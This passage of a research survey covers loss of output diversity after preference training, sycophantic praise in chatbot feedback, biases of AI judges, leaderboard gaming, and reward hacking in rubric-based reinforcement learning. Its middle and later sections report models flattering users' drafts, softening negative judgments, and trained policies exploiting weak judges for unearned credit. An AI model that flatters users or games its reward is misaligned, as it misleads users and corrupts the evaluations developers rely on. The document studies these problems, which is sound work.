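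| Measure | Original FLUX | Ordinary reward training | Training with a corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the reward model | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Coverage of art styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Variation in tone and lighting | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

The middle column shows Flow-GRPO, the training method with the highest reward and the greatest loss of variety. Systems trained this way drew nearly identical faces for different people and kept the same glossy style even when a prompt asked for black and white. Ignoring an explicit request like this is worse than having a dull default style.

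The researchers blame the reward model for overrating smooth, glossy pictures. They noticed that adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of a glossy image, and built a method that learns a similar adjustment automatically. Training with the corrected reward gave up part of the gain in score but produced more varied styles than the original model, and people in a user study preferred the resulting pictures to those from the competing methods. In this case, much of the sameness came from an error in the reward model, so correcting it improved both variety and quality.

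Language models can also lose the ability to respond differently on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. As training went on, the models increasingly failed to take the other side even when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched it. Further training only in identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary preference training should do less damage, but the result suggests that users may not always be able to get a different response by asking for one.

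### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, but Slocum and colleagues found that this soon produces nonsense. Their DPO-trained model kept writing about a doctor called Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4 one of its stories broke down into fragments of computer code. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, report that neither temperature nor instructions about what to avoid had much effect on how similar the stories were.

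Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the request instead. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee together with the probability of each. A single request tends to bring out the one most typical joke, whereas the most typical list contains several different jokes. The table compares this with asking for one text at a time and with asking for five without probabilities. The first three rows are automatic scores from 0 to 100, and the rest are people's ratings of how different two texts were, from 1 to 4:

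| Task and measure | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic measure, most of the gain came from asking for several texts at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, though on question-answering tasks. People's ratings were more favorable to verbalized sampling; for stories, they noticed almost no gain until the request included probabilities.

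The loss in quality was small, at least according to the AI judge that *Verbalized Sampling* used. The basic method lowered quality scores by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 for larger ones. Asking the model to think step by step first removed nearly all of the loss for smaller models and turned it into a gain of 1.6 points for larger ones.

Banning overused words works less well, because other words take their place. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this on 44,782 stories from 20 models. Lists of forbidden names shifted the repetition to new names and more than halved the share of names that real people have. In a better method, the model wrote the story with blanks for the names, suggested several sets of names, and passed them to a program that tracked which names earlier stories had used. The chance that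 two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4% and the names stayed about as natural, though the plots could still be the same.

Varying the prompt can change more than names. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), more detailed prompts that included one of 233 invented author biographies lowered the average similarity of AI texts modelled on prize-nominated fiction from 0.68 to 0.58. Within genres, the AI texts were then more varied than human ones, but they still didn't cover the same range. An ordinary user who types "write a story" supplies neither a biography nor the other details, and the study didn't test how much each contributed to the variety.

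Developers can also change the training objective. Slocum and colleagues separate the reward for variety from the penalty for moving away from the base policy. In effect, this raises the probability of each whole output to the power 1/T and rescales the results. With T = 10, the 98% share for style A in the earlier example returns to 60%. But this flattening makes poor outputs more common too. In their tests, the method gave more variety for a given loss of quality than raising the temperature did, and it worked best at moderate settings. On hard mathematics problems with many attempts allowed, it beat DPO, but DPO did better on easier problems.

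GX-Chen and colleagues instead add a bonus to good outputs that the base policy rarely produces. In the 90/10 example with β = 10, a bonus of (1/β) · log(0.9/0.1), about 0.22 points, would make free verse as common as couplets. They report greater variety with no loss of quality. The method still depends on the reward model to identify good outputs, so a good poem that the reward model underrates gets no bonus.

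### Whether readers notice

Readers notice the sameness when they can compare texts. Thennal D K and Hatzel collected human judgements of how similar stories were, and found that language models' stories resembled one another more than Reddit users' stories did. Someone who asks for only one bedtime story may not notice the sameness, because they have nothing to compare the story with.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers received ideas from AI. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative individually, but the stories were more similar to one another. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, and anyone rating the stories one at a time would have seen the improvement but not the loss of variety.

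These studies measured whether texts were alike but didn't test whether readers minded. A family that needs one eulogy may lose nothing if another family gets a similar one, while a child who hears a new story every night may soon tire of similar ones. Developers could test whether readers mind by asking them to choose between two sets of ten stories instead of two single stories. Those choices could show a preference for variety, but each would take about ten times as much reading.

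## When the trained system judges other work

The teacher who asked for a goldfish poem may next ask the same chatbot to mark thirty poems by the class. The chatbot is then evaluating work, as it does when it critiques a novelist's draft, reviews a research paper or gives a verdict that becomes another model's reward. Approval can distort such an evaluation twice, because preference training teaches the system to write critiques that raters like, and someone then uses its verdicts to measure quality.

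How the system's verdict is distorted depends on who reads it. Writers may approve of praise for their own drafts, so the system may be too generous to them. A developer comparing two anonymous answers has no draft of their own being judged, but the system can still favour an answer for its formatting or length.

### Praise for a user's own draft

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested how chatbots give feedback on texts. The chatbots praised a text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and gave more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was more positive than one given without such a claim.

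*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applied a feedback test of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's positivity score averaged 49.4%, and instructions to avoid sycophancy lowered it to 25.3% or 34.9%, depending on their wording. The paper treats lower scores as better. But if the score means the same thing as in the 2023 test, a model that ignored the user's claims could score about 50% by chance, so the instructions may have made a fairly neutral model too harsh. The percentages also imply that the test used only about 28 poems and 22 arguments, so the results for each type of text are imprecise.

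Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured whether praise exceeded what the user's contribution deserved. Their method adds up the praise in a reply and subtracts the amount warranted by the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. Warm congratulations for simple arithmetic suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. The table shows how often replies contained excessive praise:

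| Model | User's message alone | With "What do you think?" added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Asking for an opinion, as someone with a draft would, raised the rate in every model. The paper's overall rates for the last three models are the averages of these two columns. For GPT-5.4, the paper reports 15.1%, but the average is 11.2%, so that figure probably covers only messages that asked for an opinion.

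Excessive praise was rare where answers could be checked. Claude's rate was 0.3% in chemistry but 41.9% in moral reasoning. The study also included meaningless statements that sound profound. Claude wrote that one of them, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance," had a "poetic, contemplative quality." The study didn't include stories.

The amount of praise also changed little with the merit of the contribution. GPT-5.4's average praise score rose from 0.43 for the tenth of messages that deserved the least praise to 1.87 for the tenth that deserved the most. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrast this with a nearly 200-fold rise in warranted praise, but that figure depends heavily on their formula because they fitted the scale to labels that recorded only whether praise was excessive. The narrow range of actual praise is the more reliable finding, and it means a writer can't learn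 much from being praised.

An AI judge doesn't reliably detect sycophancy. Given one excessive reply and one acceptable reply, GPT-5.4 ranked the excessive one as more sycophantic 70% of the time, compared with 92% for the researchers' method. The method had learned from the researchers' own labels, but it still reached 84% on labels from two experienced schoolteachers, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 70%.

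Whether newer models agree with a user can depend on how the user applies pressure. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on personal choices such as a cat's name. Many recent models agreed less often when the user added "right?" to a claim than when the user asked a neutral question. But when the user first said they had already chosen an option, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement fell by 28 points when the user added "right?" and rose by 48 when the user stated a choice first. The models could answer only yes or no, and neither answer was wrong, so the test doesn't measure feedback on drafts, but it shows that a model can pass a test with one wording and fail with another. Syco-bench, which includes a test of whether models favour an idea because it is the user's, similarly found only weak links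 between its four measures of sycophancy.

Models can often judge work more harshly than they do in their replies to users. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent evaluations with their replies to users and found that the replies tended to soften or leave out negative judgments. Someone who wants a frank opinion of a draft may therefore do better to submit it without saying who wrote it or what they think of it.

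### What AI judges favour

When a judge compares two anonymous texts, its preferences for particular kinds of writing matter more than flattery. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers that differed in formatting or length but were meant to be equally good. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other:

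| Judge | Markdown formatting | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Without ties, a score of +0.76 means the judge chose the formatted answer 88% of the time. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The gap is large, but two people are too few to establish what readers generally prefer.

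The evidence on length is more mixed. All five judges usually recognised when a longer answer was more complete, choosing it over a cut-off version in 88–100% of cases. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that one AI grading system gave no credit for meaningless padding and generally lowered the score for duplicated text. But judges may still favour the longer answer in close calls. When AI judges in the multilingual test *PRIMEAPE* (2026) picked a winner where people had declared a tie, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

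Soumik also found almost no preference for whichever answer came first, but that test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. *PRIMEAPE* found that when the answers differed, judges chose whichever came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In Chen, Dong and colleagues' results for creative writing, the order of the answers changed up to 62% of one judge's verdicts, which also suggests that position still matters when the choice is difficult.

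AI judges may also favour text like their own. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written research papers win rates 14 to 28 percentage points higher than those of matched human papers. When people judged the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead, they chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. These were the pairs in which the AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the AI paper, so the result doesn't show that the human papers were better overall.

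A label alone can also change a verdict. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) varied the authorship given in a filename without changing the human-written text, and found a small bias with no clear direction. Human referees in an earlier experiment also rated a paper more highly when a Nobel laureate had signed it. Self-preference may be weaker when the results of a task can be checked. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models rejected good corrections more often when they had written the draft themselves, and found no clear sign of this in three experiments.

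AI reviewers can also be more generous than people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that human reviewers gave papers submitted to a machine-learning conference an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.8 for GPT-5 and 7.9 for both a Llama and a Qwen model. Raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking, but the AI scores also varied about half as much as the human ones, or less, which leaves less room to separate good papers from weak ones.

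### How a judge's taste becomes a reward

Developers use AI verdicts to train models as well as to test them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging over many verdicts removes most of a judge's noise but not its bias. Suppose the base policy formats half of its answers, formatting makes no difference to their quality, and a judge chooses the formatted version of an answer 88% of the time, as Gemini 2.5 Pro would without ties.

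1. The judge labels preference pairs. Where two answers differ only in formatting, the formatted one wins 88% of the time.
2. A reward model learns these labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it scores formatted answers about 2 points higher.
3. Developers train the system against that score. A 2-point lead multiplies the odds of formatting by exp(β · 2), which is about 55 at an optimization pressure of β = 2, so the share of formatted answers rises from 50% to 98%.
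4. A similar judge compares the trained system with the base policy on new prompts. The trained system wins 68% of the time, although its answers are no better.

Readers who chose formatted answers 57% of the time would prefer the trained system in only 53% of comparisons. Testing on new prompts doesn't expose the problem, because the judge in step 4 has the same bias as the one in step 1. Human ratings at the last step would reveal most of the gap.

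*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judge models favoured models trained on data written by a model related to the judge. The judge and the model that wrote the data could be the same, belong to the same family, or one could be derived from the other. Using judges from several developers helps only if their biases differ. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges, from three developers, strongly favoured markdown, so a majority vote would have kept that bias.

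### Leaderboards and the Llama 4 entry

Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to people's votes on anonymous answers, giving each AI system a score. Relying on people avoids an AI judge's biases, but a high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest scorer could raise the published score even if all the versions were equally good. If each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting more votes on the chosen version would correct this error, but it would not remove a real advantage from a style that voters like.

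Singh and colleagues also report that Arena didn't guarantee that the model version it ranked matched the one available to the public. Findeis and colleagues found, for example, that the Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick was wordier and more enthusiastic than the public one.

Votes can also become training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They describe this as overfitting to Arena, although some of the gain could be real improvement on the kinds of questions people ask there. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and, they disclose,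 had also tested private versions.

One response is to adjust rankings for style. Arena has published rankings that account for length and formatting since 2024. The method adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + c · (style of A − style of B)

where the votes determine c. If model A wins 60% of votes, its unadjusted lead is 0.41. If its heavier formatting accounts for 0.30 of that, the adjusted lead is 0.11, which corresponds to winning 53%. This has the same drawback as other corrections for length. It also corrects only for the features it includes, so an adjustment for length and formatting would leave most of the benefit of an enthusiastic tone.

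### When a rubric replaces overall approval

A rubric breaks a judgment into written criteria. An AI judge marks each one as met or not met, and if all the criteria describe desirable features, the reward is

weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Scoring work against separate criteria makes the standard visible, lets developers check individual decisions, and leaves less room for a general liking for an answer. But if a poem meets two of three equally weighted criteria, adding a clumsy couplet that meets the third can raise its reward from 67% to 100%, unless another criterion penalises clumsiness.

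Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' decisions. The table shows the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected:

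| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, training increasingly rewarded answers for things they hadn't done. In about a third of the errors, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer had met only some of them. In others, it credited a claim the answer had only implied, or accepted text that was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made about one seventh as many errors, with the different kinds in similar proportions.

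Training with the stronger judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. AI judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained model, while AI judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the rubric's criteria had positive weights, so none directly deducted marks for an added error or irrelevant remark. The judges without a rubric may also have been biased, but a general bias towards longer answers would have favoured the trained model, which makes their preference for the original more convincing.

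Several 2026 papers propose changing the rubric. *RubricArmor* repairs faults before training begins, *MetaRubric* revises the criteria during training in response to the system's mistakes, and *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each step so that the system can't rely on one fixed template. Random omission makes a known list harder to exploit, but adding a missing criterion requires revising the rubric, which depends on someone or something noticing the gap. *MetaRubric* measures success with a panel of stronger AI judges, so a bias that the panel shares with the training judge could go unnoticed.

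Human graders can face the same difficulty. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean language and literature majors scored 24 AI essays and six student essays on 16 criteria. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points higher out of 100 and received perfect spelling scores in all 72 ratings. But the students had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, where the graders agreed least. Six student essays are too few to establish how students compare with AI in general, but the study does show how a total score can favour the qualities that are easiest to specify. Training on that total would reward further polish, while small and inconsistent differences in creativity would have less influence.

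### Checking whether a critique finds the fault

Researchers can test a critique without asking whether anyone likes it, by planting a fault in the work and checking whether the critique finds it. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, made 1,300 stories with deliberate writing problems. The models they tested gave specific and mostly accurate feedback, but often missed the biggest problem and misjudged when to criticise and when to praise. A writer could easily approve of such feedback, since each comment might be right even if the feedback misses the main fault.

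The organisers of a large AI conference measured both approval of AI reviews and error detection. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses to an optional survey, in which authors and reviewers preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The researchers also planted errors in published papers, and their review system caught more of them than the underlying language model did alone. The second result is better evidence that the system finds mistakes, but it does not compare the system with human reviewers.

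Planted faults can become a proxy too. If every test story contains one, a critic that always reports a fault will score well, so the test also needs stories without faults and a penalty for false alarms. Another limit is that researchers can plant only the faults they know how to make. A continuity error is easy to insert, but a competent but dull story has no single fault to find. An unusual choice may also be a mistake in one story and essential to another.

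Developers can instead train a critic on people's ratings of feedback, as *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Only 7.5% of the resulting feedback received one of the two lowest quality scores out of five, but the paper acknowledges that the critic reflects its annotators' consensus, which may not suit a particular author's intentions. Researchers could also have writers revise their drafts with and without the critic's help, then ask readers to compare the results without knowing which is which. This would still measure approval, but it would be approval of the story, from readers whom the critic's feedback could not have flattered. Researchers would also have to ask the writers whether the revised story was still the one they wanted to write.
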